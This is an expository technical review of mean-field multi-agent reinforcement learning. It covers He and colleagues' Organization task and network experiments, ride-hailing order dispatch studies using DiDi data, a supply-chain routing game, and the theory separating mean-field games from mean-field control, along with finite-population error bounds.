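A worker's reward has three parts: a personal reward for its own action, a shared reward that depends on everyone's actions, and a bonus equal to a fraction of the previous step's total reward. Workers cannot observe the company's health directly, only whether it has received few, several or many orders. They also see their colleagues' actions, but in the original version one observation in five is wrong.

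The best policy is for everyone to choose group when orders are meager and self when there are many. In between, group should outnumber self by exactly one, because a larger majority brings no further benefit and each extra worker who chooses group gives up a personal reward. With two workers, the best policy is worth 226.9, compared with 198 for always choosing balance and 132 for always choosing group.

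The task has action anonymity, since only the number of workers choosing each action matters. But the shared reward jumps when the majority changes, so it is not an average of pairwise terms.

### Four workers in a diamond

He and colleagues show what the pairwise factorization can lose in an example with four workers and a single round of choices. The workers form a ring, in which worker 1 is linked to workers 2 and 4 but not to worker 3.

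One simple set of payoffs, inferred from the reported totals, reproduces the optimum here and in the larger organizations below. A worker earns 4 for self, 1 for balance and 0 for group. Every worker also receives 2 if group outnumbers self, or 1 if they are tied. If self outnumbers group, the shared payoff must be a loss, because otherwise four workers choosing self would earn at least 16, more than under any other plan.

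The pairwise approach gives each link in the ring its own term:

$$Q(\boldsymbol{a}) = q_{12}(a_1,a_2)+q_{23}(a_2,a_3)+q_{34}(a_3,a_4)+q_{41}(a_4,a_1)$$

A term contains the personal rewards of the two linked workers and a shared reward calculated as if these two were the entire company. To find the best plan, He and colleagues eliminate one worker at a time. Worker 4 appears only in the last two terms, so they first find its best action for every combination of actions by workers 1 and 3:

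$$V(a_1,a_3) = \max_{a_4}\big[q_{34}(a_3,a_4)+q_{41}(a_4,a_1)\big]$$

They eliminate workers 3 and 2 in the same way, choose the best action for worker 1, and then read off the others' actions. This gives two plans, each with a total reward of 12. Repeating the calculation with a shared reward that depends on all four workers gives a plan that earns 13.

| Actions of workers 1 to 4 | Personal rewards | Shared reward, all four | Total |
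|---|---|---|---|
| self, group, group, group | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| group, self, self, group | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| self, balance, group, group | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The first and last plans differ only in worker 2, who switches from group to balance. Group still outnumbers self two to one across the company, so the shared reward stays the same and worker 2 gains a point. But the term for workers 1 and 2 now has one worker choosing self and none choosing group, so it includes a loss from a self majority that the company as a whole doesn't have.

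He and colleagues also tried a version in which each worker responds to the mean action of its two neighbours. They found a Nash equilibrium that alternates self and group around the ring, which again earns 12. Workers 1 and 3 both choose self in this plan, and neither is in the other's neighbourhood. (With the payoffs inferred above, the pairwise terms would also rank this plan above the first two in the table.)

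In the 2020 experiments, four workers that each predicted their colleagues' individual actions learned the better combination. When the company was in better health, two chose the group action, one chose balance and one chose self. Independent actor-critics did not learn the optimal policy.

### Five networks

The diamond is a planning exercise with deliberately restricted rewards, whereas a mean-field learner receives its actual reward, including the part that depends on distant colleagues, so it might still do well. To test this, He and colleagues trained between 27 and 100 workers on five networks. In the fully connected network, all workers are neighbours, like employees on one project. The tree represents a hierarchy, and the star represents a head office with subsidiaries. The other two are a circle, in which each worker has one neighbour on either side, and a lattice.

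They gave the neighbours' mean action to the critics of MADDPG and their own interactive advantage actor-critic (IA2C), rather than using MF-Q or MF-AC. Both learned the same policies. The networks determined only whose actions went into the mean. The reward always depended on the whole company, so the optimum is the same for all five networks, 3,180 with 27 workers and 11,910 with 100.

| Network | Value, 27 workers | Share of optimum | Value, 100 workers | Share of optimum |
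|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,180 | 100% | 11,910 | 100% |
| Lattice | 2,820 | 89% | 9,450 | 79% |
| Circle | 2,700 | 85% | 9,960 | 84% |
| Star | 1,740 | 55% | 6,120 | 51% |
| Tree | 1,620 | 51% | 6,000 | 50% |

He and colleagues attribute the poor results on the tree and the star to their many two-agent neighbourhoods, which are hard to coordinate without knowing what happens outside them. But neighbourhood size cannot be the whole explanation. The lattice has larger neighbourhoods than the circle and did better with 27 workers, but the circle did better with 40, 80 and 100, and the two were equal with 60.

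Under the inferred payoffs, the best arrangement for 27 workers is 13 choosing self and 14 choosing group, which earns $13\times 4 + 27\times 2 = 106$ per step. The reported optimum is exactly 30 times this amount. For 100 workers, the best arrangement is 49 choosing self, 50 choosing group and one choosing balance, which earns 397 per step, and the reported optimum is again 30 times as much.

On the circle, the values match an arrangement in which one worker in three chooses self and the rest choose group. With 27 workers, nine choose self, which gives $30\times(9\times 4+27\times 2) = 2{,}700$. The same rule, with the number choosing self rounded down, gives the exact value at all five company sizes. We would also expect this arrangement if workers applied the optimal rule locally. Among a worker and its two neighbours, group outnumbers self by one when two choose group and one chooses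 self. Across the whole company, this produces a much larger majority than needed, and four of the 27 workers give up the reward for self unnecessarily.

The tree's value is always 60 per worker, which is what the workers would earn if they all chose group or all chose balance. The star's value is always 120 higher, as if one worker chose self and all the others chose group. A neighbourhood of two is too small for anyone to choose self, because two workers must choose group to outnumber one who chooses self. These readings are inferences from the totals, and other mixtures of actions could give some of the same values.

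The results also limit Yang and colleagues' defence of small neighbourhoods, which was that distant agents still affect one another through chains of neighbours. In this task, a distant worker changes everyone's reward immediately, without affecting the actions of anyone in between. A critic given only the local mean may therefore receive different rewards for the same inputs. Like an independent learner, it does not account for the actions of the workers left out of that mean.

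### Counting everyone

The rival method replaces the mean action with the action configuration, the list of how many workers choose each action. Both MADDPG and IA2C reached the optimum with it at every company size. In the IA2C version, workers cannot observe their colleagues' actions reliably, so each worker has to estimate the counts:

1. It starts with a set of possible policies for each colleague and a probability for each policy.
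2. It uses these to calculate the probability of every possible configuration.
3. It compares the configurations with its noisy observations and updates the probabilities of the policies.
4. It draws a predicted action for each colleague, counts the predictions and gives the counts to its critic.

The second step would be impractical if the worker had to list every joint action. He and colleagues avoid this by adding one colleague at a time. Suppose one colleague chooses group with probability 0.9 and otherwise self, while another chooses group with probability 0.6 and otherwise self. After the first colleague, there are two configurations, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After the second, there are three:

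- two group: $0.9\times 0.6 = 0.54$
- one of each: $0.9\times 0.4 + 0.1\times 0.6 = 0.42$
- two self: $0.1\times 0.4 = 0.04$

The two ways of getting one of each share a single entry, which keeps the list short. With 99 colleagues and three actions, the list has 5,050 entries.

The candidate policies need not include the right one. In the two-worker experiments of 2020, none of the five candidates was correct, but the worker still predicted its colleague's action in about 88.6% of episodes. A later version, in *Reinforcement learning in many-agent settings under partial observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2022), uses a Dirichlet distribution instead, much like POMFQ in the battle games, and its predictions become more accurate as the number of agents grows.

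Counting makes training slower. Averaged over all networks and company sizes, the mean-field learners needed 43.35% fewer episodes to converge. This figure overstates the benefit of averaging, because it includes the networks on which they converged to worse policies. He and colleagues also found that training took longest on the fully connected network and the lattice, which have the largest neighbourhoods, so some of the reduction probably came from considering fewer colleagues. The fairest comparison is of training time on the fully connected network, where both methods reached the same policy.

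### Was the average to blame?

He and colleagues conclude that the faster training came at a "debilitating cost", because the mean-field learners found the optimal policy on only one of the five networks. But their experiment changed two things at once, since the rival critics received counts over the whole company, while the mean-field learners received an average over only the neighbours.

The fully connected network separates the two changes, because both critics there have information about everyone. The mean-field learners reached the optimum at every size on this network, as expected, because counts and averages are equivalent when the number of workers is fixed. On the other networks, they lost value because the reward depended on colleagues outside their neighbourhoods. Counts restricted to the same neighbours would also have left out those colleagues.

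A direct test would be to give the workers on the tree an average over the whole company. The network affects only the average, so this would make the tree equivalent to the fully connected case, and the loss should disappear. For a designer, this means choosing neighbourhoods by whose actions affect the reward, even if the agents work or communicate mainly with a few others.

That may be difficult if the agents can observe only a few colleagues. Sampling worked well in larger systems with smoother rewards, but it would not easily replace the full average here. With 100 workers, the best arrangement has a majority of one, so the shares choosing group and self differ by 0.01. A random sample of 25 workers would estimate this difference with a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is too imprecise to show which action is more common.

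Later work supports the view that a summary of the whole company can be enough. In *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems*, He, Doshi and Banerjee (2023) trained a network to compress a worker's observations into a short code and to predict from that code the next public observation and the mix of actions across the population. Workers whose critics received the code as an input learned the optimal policy in about 2 million steps, in fully connected companies of 30 and 100. The earlier Dirichlet method needed more than 3.5 million.

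The same paper tested a company that can grow and shrink, with a manager who hires and fires employees. A plain average of the employees' actions would hide the company's size, but the new critic also receives the noisy action counts, which reveal its size. The manager learned to hire eight employees, the optimal number.

### Predicting a network of learners

Researchers can also use the mean field to predict what a network of learning agents will do, even if the agents never receive an average. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) tests such predictions on agents that repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each agent has one Q-value per action, chooses by a Boltzmann policy, and earns the average payoff from playing a two-player game with each of its neighbours. All agents share a resource,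 which grows when enough of them cooperate and changes the payoffs of the game.

To make a prediction, the researchers assume that every neighbour cooperates with the average probability for the whole population, independently of the others. The expected change in an agent's Q-value for action $a$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta q(a)] = \alpha\,x(a)\,\big[\mu(a)-q(a)\big],$$

where $x(a)$ is the probability of choosing the action and $\mu(a)$ is its expected payoff against an average neighbour. In one of their games, cooperating pays 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If 60% of the population cooperates, the expected payoff is $0.6\times 5+0.4\times 1=3.4$. An agent whose Q-value for cooperating is 2, and who cooperates with probability 0.6, raises that value by 0.336 on average at a learning rate of 0.4. Wang and colleagues turn this rule into an equation for how the distribution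 of Q-values across the population changes over time.

They compared the predictions with simulations on four kinds of network:

- random regular graphs, in which all agents have the same number of neighbours
- Erdős–Rényi graphs, which link agents at random
- Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few agents have very many neighbours
- random geometric graphs, which link agents that are close to one another

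With 1,000 agents and an average of four neighbours each, the predictions generally followed the simulated levels of cooperation and of the resource. Across the population sizes and numbers of neighbours tested, the typical error was around 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error generally fell as the population grew and agents had more neighbours.

The fit was visibly worse on random geometric graphs, especially for the resource. Wang and colleagues suggest that local correlation is the cause. On these graphs, an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, so they learn from overlapping experiences and are less independent than the prediction assumes. Unequal numbers of neighbours seem to matter less, because each agent's payoff is an average over its neighbours, so an agent with four average neighbours has the same expected payoff as one with forty.

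This payoff satisfies the pairwise factorization exactly, which makes the game much easier for a mean-field method than the Organization task. When rewards vary smoothly with the level of cooperation, an error of 0.01 hardly changes the payoffs. But in a company of 100, the same error amounts to one worker, enough to turn a majority for "group" into a tie.

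## Ride-hailing: assigning orders to thousands of drivers

Ride-hailing drivers choose among passenger requests that appear and vanish within minutes, so there is no fixed list of actions to average over, unlike in the Organization task, where workers have the same three actions at every step. Li, Qin and colleagues (2019) adapted the actor-critic version of the method to this problem in *Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using data from DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company where several of them worked. The mean action raised income in their simulations, but by less than other parts of the design did. There appears to be no published report of a mean-field dispatcher in a working service.

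### Which order should a driver take?

Dispatching means assigning waiting orders to free drivers. Li and colleagues want to maximize the total value of all orders served in a day. The most expensive order is not always the best, because a long trip to a suburb pays well but leaves the driver where few people need a ride, while a cheaper trip to the business district may lead straight to the next passenger.

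Their model has these parts:

- An agent is a driver who is currently online, so the number of agents changes during the day.
- An agent observes its location, the time and whether it is on a trip.
- An action is one order within a radius $r$ of the driver, described by its origin and destination.
- The reward is the price of the trip, plus a small multiple of the "destination potential", minus a penalty for a long drive to the passenger.

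The destination potential is the number of orders at a trip's destination minus the number of drivers there. It counts only if orders outnumber drivers where the trip starts. It discourages drivers from heading to places that already have too many drivers.

Li and colleagues make the order an input to the policy network, or actor. The usual design, with one output for each action, does not work here because the number of available orders and their destinations keep changing. The actor takes the driver's observation $o$ and the features of one order $a$, and returns a ranking value $\mu(o,a)$. It runs once for every available order, and a Boltzmann policy turns the values into probabilities, however many orders there are. Because similar orders have similar features, experience with one trip to the business district also helps the actor rank the next.

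### A mean action without a list of actions

In the original method, the mean action gives the share of neighbours taking each action. Shares of individual orders would be of little use, since only one driver can serve an order and the list soon changes. Li and colleagues replace them with a single ratio:

$$\bar{a}^j = \frac{\text{drivers arriving in the neighbourhood of } j}{\text{orders available to } j}$$

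The neighbourhood has a radius of $2r$, because two drivers can compete for an order only if their circles of radius $r$ overlap. In the paper's example, a driver finishes a trip in an area with two drivers and three available orders, so the mean action is 2/3.

This number measures crowding and is no longer an average of actions, but it still reflects what the other drivers did, because the trips they accepted determine where they end up. A critic that receives it can learn that a trip to the business district is worth much more when few other drivers arrive there than when many do.

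The ratio of drivers to orders doesn't show how many drivers are competing, which affects a driver's chance of a conflict. Suppose the ratio includes the driver itself, and every driver picks one of the same available orders at random. With one rival and three orders, the ratio is 2/3, and the chance that the rival picks the driver's order is 33%. With 199 rivals and 300 orders, the ratio is still 2/3, but the chance that at least one rival picks the driver's order is 49%.

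### One driver's decision

Suppose a driver can choose a trip to the business district, a trip to a suburb or a short local trip, and the actor gives them ranking values of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40. At a temperature of 1, the driver picks them with probabilities of 37%, 34% and 29%. At 0.1, the probabilities are 62%, 31% and 7%, and at 0.01 the driver almost always goes to the business district. Training starts at 1 and ends at 0.01. (The paper gives these as values of β, but its formula multiplies by β, so they make sense only as values of $T$.)

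Suppose the prices, scaled between 0 and 1, are 0.5 for a trip to the business district and 0.8 for a trip to the suburb. The business district has 40 more orders than drivers, and the suburb has 30 more drivers than orders. The paper weights the destination potential by 0.01, so the reward is $0.5+0.4=0.9$ for the business district trip and $0.8-0.3=0.5$ for the suburb trip. The cheaper trip now has the higher reward.

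The driver takes the order and arrives where there are two drivers for three orders. The training program stores the ratio 2/3 with the trip. If the critic values the driver's new situation at 1.2, its target for the trip is $0.9+0.95\times1.2=2.04$, where 0.95 is the discount. The actor should then learn to rank such trips higher, but the published formula for this step is incomplete. It comes from a method in which the actor's output is the action itself, and the paper doesn't explain how to apply it when the output is a ranking value.

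As in MF-AC, a trained driver chooses without the mean action, so it may miss unusual crowding. Li and colleagues value this independence because it avoids a "single point of failure", since drivers could keep choosing orders if a central computer broke down. But two drivers may pick the same order, and the one who doesn't get it then has to choose again.

The paper also extends the 2018 convergence theorem to Q-functions that are linear in fixed features. Like the original, the new theorem has contradictory assumptions, because it requires the temperature to fall to zero but stay above a positive limit.

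### Results in two simulators

The first simulator divides a city into hexagonal cells about 1.2 kilometres apart and moves in steps of ten minutes. It draws its orders from three weeks of DiDi records and has about 7,000 drivers. A driver's neighbourhood is simply its cell. Li and colleagues compared their mean-field learners with independent learners and with simple rules, measuring each method against random assignment:

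| Method | Income | Share of orders served | Average destination potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest trips first | −4.60% | +3.15% | +6.36% |
| Highest prices first | +4.78% | −6.21% | −20.55% |
| Independent learners | +6.27% | +4.67% | +54.33% |
| Mean-field learners | +7.78% | +5.35% | +66.74% |

The two kinds of learner had the same networks, except that the mean-field critic also received the mean action. This extra input increased income by 1.4% and orders served by about 0.6%. Learning without the mean action therefore accounted for most of the improvement over random assignment.

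The choice of reward mattered more. In a separate test with a tenth of the orders, independent learners rewarded only with their own income beat random assignment by 0.36%. Adding the destination potential to the reward raised the margin to 2.97%. The potential gives every learner some information about where the other drivers are, so the mean action may add less. Drivers rewarded with the average income of all drivers did slightly worse than random, probably because one driver's effect on the average was too small to distinguish from noise.

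The second simulator, also from DiDi, uses exact coordinates and about 9,000 drivers, and passengers may cancel if the driver takes too long. The baseline was central matching with the Hungarian algorithm, also called Kuhn–Munkres, which finds the best one-to-one assignment for all drivers and orders together. Suppose driver 1 is 1 kilometre from order A and 2 from order B, while driver 2 is 2 kilometres from A and 6 from B. Both drivers are closer to A. Central matching gives A to driver 2 and B to driver 1, for a total of 4 kilometres, whereas giving A to driver 1 and B to driver 2 would total 7.

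The mean-field learners earned 0.32% more than central matching when cancellations were ignored, but only 0.06% more when they were counted. Their passengers waited 5.49% longer. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, so the 0.06% difference is best treated as a tie. Independent learners earned 0.48% less than central matching when cancellations were counted, so the mean action helped.

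Central matching was also at a disadvantage because it minimized pick-up distance, while the methods were compared on income. A stronger baseline would match drivers and orders by their estimated long-term value. Li and colleagues discuss such a method, which Xu and colleagues published in 2018, but did not test against it.

### Later mean-field methods

Shou and Di (2020), in *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that human drivers care about their own earnings and may not follow a policy trained on an artificial reward such as the 2019 design's destination potential. They used a mean-field actor-critic to model where idle drivers look for passengers, and then changed the drivers' actual earnings. In one case study, a service charge that varied with local conditions improved the platform's objective by 8.4%. In another, a $5.10 toll for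 taxis entering Manhattan's business district improved the city planners' objective by 7.9%.

A local ratio also leaves out conditions in the rest of the city. Song, Hu and colleagues added citywide supply and demand information in *Mean-Field Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Order Dispatch Algorithm*. They report higher driver income and more orders served than with existing algorithms, in a simulator built from historical data.

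*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which each vehicle responds to the distribution of the whole fleet. The method sends empty vehicles to areas with predicted demand while keeping a minimum level of service in every residential area. In a simulation of Shenzhen, it handled tens of thousands of vehicles and needed no retraining when the fleet size changed. It assumes that vehicles always go where the platform sends them.

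### A comparison in 2026

The most direct recent test is *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026), a simulator in which 1,000 shared vehicles serve real trip requests from Manhattan. Its mean-field method averages information about the orders of 30 neighbours, whereas the 2019 method divides the number of drivers by the number of orders. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as following the original. Averaging orders can mislead, because a trip north and a trip south may average out to no movement.

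All the learning methods in the benchmark estimate a value for every pair of vehicle and order, and then leave the assignment to central matching. To explore, they add noise to these values. Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds. One forces randomly chosen pairs into the assignment, while the other adds random numbers in proportion to the spread of the values. The table gives the share of orders that each method assigned to a vehicle:

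| Method | Off-peak, forced pairs | Off-peak, scaled noise | Peak, forced pairs | Peak, scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field learners | 83.6% | 97.5% | 71.6% | 80.2% |
| Independent learners (REDA) | 91.0% | 96.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| Assignment-Net | 75.4% | 95.8% | 73.7% | 87.2% |
| Matching by distance (no exploration) | 93.9% | 93.9% | 74.1% | 74.1% |

With scaled noise, the mean-field learners beat independent learners by about one percentage point and distance matching by four to six. With forced pairs, they fell behind both. The choice of noise changed their off-peak result by 14 points, far more than the mean action raised or lowered it. Testing only one kind of noise could therefore easily lead to the wrong conclusion about averaging.

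Assignment-Net also learns independently, but its network tracks the sequence of stops on each vehicle's route. At peak times, this helped much more than information about neighbours. Assignment-Net was also faster, taking about 0.1 minutes to simulate an hour of traffic, compared with about 0.5 minutes for the mean-field method. Over 500 rounds of training, this saves more than three hours.

A fully central learner may do better still. In *Triple-BERT*, Zhao and Li (2025) trained one policy for all drivers together. In a Manhattan simulation, it earned about 12% more reward than the best of five earlier methods, none of which used a mean field. The policy failed to converge unless its first layers had been trained as independent learners, and Zhao and Li concede that it is more sensitive to a single point of failure.

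### What runs in live services

The dispatchers known to work in practice assign orders centrally. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DiDi's system learns how valuable each situation is for a driver, and a matching algorithm uses these values to assign orders. In a two-week live test in five cities, it raised drivers' income by 1.3%, with the gains concentrated in the larger cities.

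The closest thing to a deployed multi-agent dispatcher is a related method by Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2019). They write that they designed a hybrid system to deploy their model on DiDi's platform, but their reported experiments used a small test environment and a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Ridesharing* (Qin, Zhu and Ye, 2021) still listed coordinating agents among the field's core challenges. Qin and Ye had both worked on the 2019 mean-field study.

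DiDi's more recent live tests also involve central systems. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the company's matching pipeline with a network that builds the whole assignment one pair at a time. In 14 days of live traffic in three cities, the network increased the share of completed orders by 3.86% and the value of trips by 2.97% compared with the existing Kuhn–Munkres system. In offline tests, two multi-agent methods completed between 0.7% and 2.5% fewer orders than the Kuhn–Munkres system. Neither was a mean-field method, so the result is only indirect evidence about averaging.

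GenMatch does use averages inside its network. Averaging removes counts, so Liu and colleagues also give the network the number of drivers competing for each order and the number of orders open to each driver. In an offline test, leaving out these counts reduced the share of completed orders by 0.25% and the value of trips by 0.40%.

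## A routing game: when the distribution of states matters too

Drivers who make the same choice add traffic to different roads if they start in different places. Even an average of the whole population's actions leaves this out. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) uses a routing game to show what to average instead. The game belongs to a different branch of mean-field theory from MF-Q, with different guarantees and limits.

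### Fifty-six roads

The game is modelled on shipping goods through a supply chain. The network has five origins, five destinations and two layers of four intermediate nodes each. An agent's state is its origin and destination, which it cannot choose, so there are 25 states. The agent picks one node in each layer, so it has 16 possible actions. Every route consists of three one-way roads, and the network has $20+16+20=56$ roads in total.

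The travel time on road $e$ depends on its load $m_e$, the share of the population that uses it:

$$\ell_e(m_e) = \tau_e + \alpha_e\frac{m_e}{c_e} + \beta_e\left(\frac{m_e}{c_e}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau_e$ is the time on an empty road, $c_e$ is its capacity, and $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ set how quickly the road becomes congested. An agent's reward falls with the total time on its three roads and includes a small fixed penalty for the route. The game lasts one step.

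The mean action of the whole population gives the share of agents choosing each pair of intermediate nodes, which is the load on each of the 16 roads between the two layers. It does not determine the loads on the other 40 roads. Suppose half the agents start at origin 1 and half at origin 2, and that half of all agents go through node 1 and the rest through node 2. If everyone from origin 1 uses node 1 and everyone from origin 2 uses node 2, two roads each carry 50% of the population. If the agents from each origin split evenly, four roads each carry 25%. With $\tau_e=\alpha_e=\beta_e=1$ and a capacity of 0.5, the travel time on each of these roads is 3 in the first case and 1.75 in the second.

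The mean action is the same in both cases, and so is the distribution of origins. To tell them apart, one needs the population distribution over pairs of state and action, written $\nu(x,a)$, which has $25\times16=400$ entries. But agents affect one another only through the roads, so the 56 loads are enough:

$$m = \sum_{x,a}\nu(x,a)\,f(x,a)$$

The vector $f(x,a)$ has a 1 for each of the three roads on the route and a 0 for each of the other 53. The loads are therefore an average of one vector per agent, like the mean action, except that each vector records the roads the agent uses.

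### Learning what to average

The learner in this game does not know which roads a route uses. It has a fixed set of records, each from a population with its own mix of destinations and habits. A record contains one agent's state, action and reward, along with the states and actions of a random sample of the population. The learned model predicts the reward as follows:

1. It describes each sampled agent by 26 numbers, which are one-hot vectors for the origin, the destination and the action.
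2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each description into 56 new numbers.
3. The model averages these 56 numbers over the sample.
4. A second network receives the average and a description of the agent in question, and predicts that agent's reward.

Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the squared prediction error. It doesn't require the 56 outputs to match individual roads, but a summary that captures congestion well will predict rewards better.

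The encoder has to come before the average. Averaging the 26 raw numbers across agents first would show that half the sample starts at origin 1 and half goes through node 1, but not whether these are the same agents, and no later network could recover that information. The experiment confirmed that the order makes no difference with a sample of one agent, since there is nothing to average.

Makkar and colleagues compared six models with similar numbers of weights. The ranking is for the largest amount of data, 200,000 records with 1,024 sampled agents each:

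| Information about the population | Rank |
|---|---|
| Exact road loads | 1 (practically tied) |
| Road loads in the sample | 1 (practically tied) |
| Learned summary | 3 |
| Average of the raw descriptions | 4 |
| None | 5 |
| Shares of the sample in all 400 state–action pairs | Worse than the learned summary on average |

The order was the same for the error of the predicted rewards and for the Nash gap, another name for exploitability. To measure the gap, the researchers computed an approximate equilibrium from each model's predictions, then used the true rewards to calculate how much an agent could gain on average if it were the only one to switch routes. The equilibrium computed from the true rewards had a gap of only $9.58\times10^{-6}$, on a scale where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The larger gaps of the learned models therefore come mostly from prediction errors.

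The full distribution did poorly even though it contains everything the road loads do. It is a noisier input, because 1,024 agents spread over 400 pairs leave fewer than three per pair. The share in a typical pair therefore has a random error of about 62%, compared with 12% to 14% for the load on a typical road. Adding up the 20 or 25 pairs that use a road would remove most of this noise, but the network first has to learn which pairs to add. The network's first layer was also narrow, because 400 inputs use up many weights. Makkar and colleagues acknowledge that a different design or longer training could change its performance.

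The learned summary also had an advantage, because its encoder produced exactly 56 numbers, the true number of roads, which a designer would not usually know in advance. All the tests used the same road network. They are good evidence that encoding before averaging helps in this game, but they do not show how well the method works when the right summary size is unknown.

For games with several steps, the paper also proves that the Nash gap shrinks with the square root of the number of records and of $K$, the number of agents observed at a time. This requires data that cover a near-equilibrium policy and at least one good response to it. Even with unlimited records, an error of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ remains, much as in SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. The algorithm used in the proof has to compare every candidate model and policy, which is impractical, so the experiments tested only its way of learning a summary.

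### Equilibrium or optimum

Choosing routes for the agents takes more than predicting travel times, because what is best for each driver may be bad for the drivers as a group. Mean-field theory treats finding what is best for each agent and finding what is best for the group as separate problems. Both assume an infinite population, in which no single agent affects the distribution of states. Let $J(\pi;\eta)$ be the expected total reward of one agent that follows policy $\pi$ while everyone else follows $\eta$.

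A mean-field game asks for an equilibrium, which is a policy $\eta_*$ that is a best response to the population distribution it produces:

$$J(\eta_*;\eta_*) \ge J(\pi;\eta_*)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

Mean-field control asks for the policy that gives the population the highest average reward:

$$\max_{\eta}\;J(\eta;\eta)$$

In the game, an agent considers changing its own policy while the population stays fixed. In the control problem, a central planner changes everyone's policy at once and accounts for the resulting congestion.

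Suppose drivers can choose between a wide road, which always takes 60 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes $60x$ minutes if a share $x$ of them use it. The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is on the wide one, so in equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road and the trip takes 60 minutes. A planner minimizing the average travel time, $60(x^2+1-x)$, would send half the drivers each way, for an average of 45 minutes. This split is not an equilibrium, because each driver on the wide road could save 30 minutes by switching.

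The two problems also require different computations. According to *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the infinite limit turns the competitive problem into a fixed-point equation and the cooperative one into a high-dimensional single-agent problem. Solving the game means finding a policy that is a best response to the population distribution it produces, for example through the repeated best responses described earlier. In the control problem, the planner solves one decision problem whose state is the entire population distribution.

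MF-Q is a learning algorithm for a finite number of agents, and it can serve either aim depending on the rewards. If the penalty for each of 100 drivers is its own travel time, the only stable outcomes have at least 99 drivers on the narrow road. If every driver's penalty is instead the average travel time, the only stable outcome is an even split.

| | MF-Q | Mean-field game | Mean-field control |
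|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Finite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Summary of the others | Average action of an agent's neighbours | Distribution over states, or over states and actions | Distribution over states, or over states and actions |
| Who chooses | Each agent | One representative agent | A central planner |
| Result | A Q-function and a policy for each agent | A policy that is a best response to its own distribution | The best common policy |
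| Average time in the two-road example | Depends on the rewards | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

*Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction, noting that the average in MF-Q contains no distribution of states and does not require an infinite population. MF-Q's Q-function does receive the state $s$, which could in principle list where every agent is. But that list would grow with the population, and in the routing game, even a list of all origins and destinations, together with the mean action, would not show which agents took which route.

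In games with several steps, even the right summary of the present may not be enough. Suppose all drivers cross a bridge and then turn left or right. Two populations can look identical on the bridge even if everyone in one will turn left and everyone in the other will turn right. A driver planning to turn left will hit a jam in the first case and find an empty road in the second. Makkar and colleagues use a similar two-step example to prove that the value of an action can depend on both current and future summaries. Their value functions therefore take the whole sequence of summaries as input, whereas MF-Q's Q-function takes only the current mean action.

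### What an infinite population buys

In a finite population, the share of agents in each state varies at random, though less as the population grows. In the limit, this randomness disappears and the policy alone determines how the distribution changes. A representative agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the number of agents no longer appears in the computation.

Going back to a finite population introduces an error. Carmona and Laurière give a typical result for mean-field control: the expected discounted value of a policy with $N$ agents differs from its value in the limit by $O(1/\sqrt{N})$. The result has several conditions:

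- There are finitely many states and actions.
- There is no common noise, meaning random events that affect all agents together.
- Both calculations start from the same distribution of agents.
- The discount and the bounds on how sharply the game responds to changes stay fixed as $N$ grows.

A snowstorm is common noise. It slows every driver at once, so its effect does not average out however many drivers there are. Mean-field theory can still handle common noise, but the population distribution remains random as the number of drivers goes to infinity. The last condition excludes rules with sudden jumps, such as the shared reward in the Organization task.

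The error bound also limits how much worse the infinite problem's best policy can be when used with $N$ agents. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, that policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy for $N$ agents, because its value in the infinite problem can be up to $\varepsilon$ too high and the other policy's value up to $\varepsilon$ too low.

For games, the corresponding question is how much an agent in the finite population could gain by abandoning the mean-field equilibrium. Yang bounds this gain by $C/\sqrt{N}$ in a framework built for agents that act at different times, where $C$ does not depend on how many agents act in each step. The framework uses the distribution of agents over observations, which is defined even when most agents are idle. If $B$ of the $N$ agents act in a step, the next distribution is a mixture with weight $B/N$ on the acting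 agents' transitions and $1 - B/N$ on the idle agents' transitions.

This bound requires rewards, transitions and policies to change smoothly with the distribution. Transitions also must not react too strongly to the population. Acting must make agents in different states more similar in where they go next, and a state's value must fall enough as it becomes more crowded. In a resource-selection game and a queueing game, Yang's algorithm performed almost equally well whether one agent or all of them acted in each step.

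### When a million agents are too few

A bound of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ can hide a very large constant. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, worked out how the error depends on the length of the game. They assume only that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, so that a change in the population distribution changes them at most in proportion. For a game of $H$ steps, an agent can gain at most

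$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2\,(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

by deviating from the mean-field equilibrium. The number $L$ limits how much one step can magnify a difference between two population distributions. For $L=1$, the bound becomes $O(H^3/\sqrt{N})$. For $L$ above 1, it grows exponentially with the length of the game. At $L=2$, each additional step requires about four times as many agents to keep the error at the same level.

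A better proof could not remove the exponential growth. Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states and two actions in which, for every $H$ and $N$, either $N$ is at least of order $2^H$ or every agent can gain an amount of order $H$ by deviating. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can earn at most $H$ in total. Unless the population is exponentially large in $H$, the possible gain is therefore a fixed fraction of that maximum.

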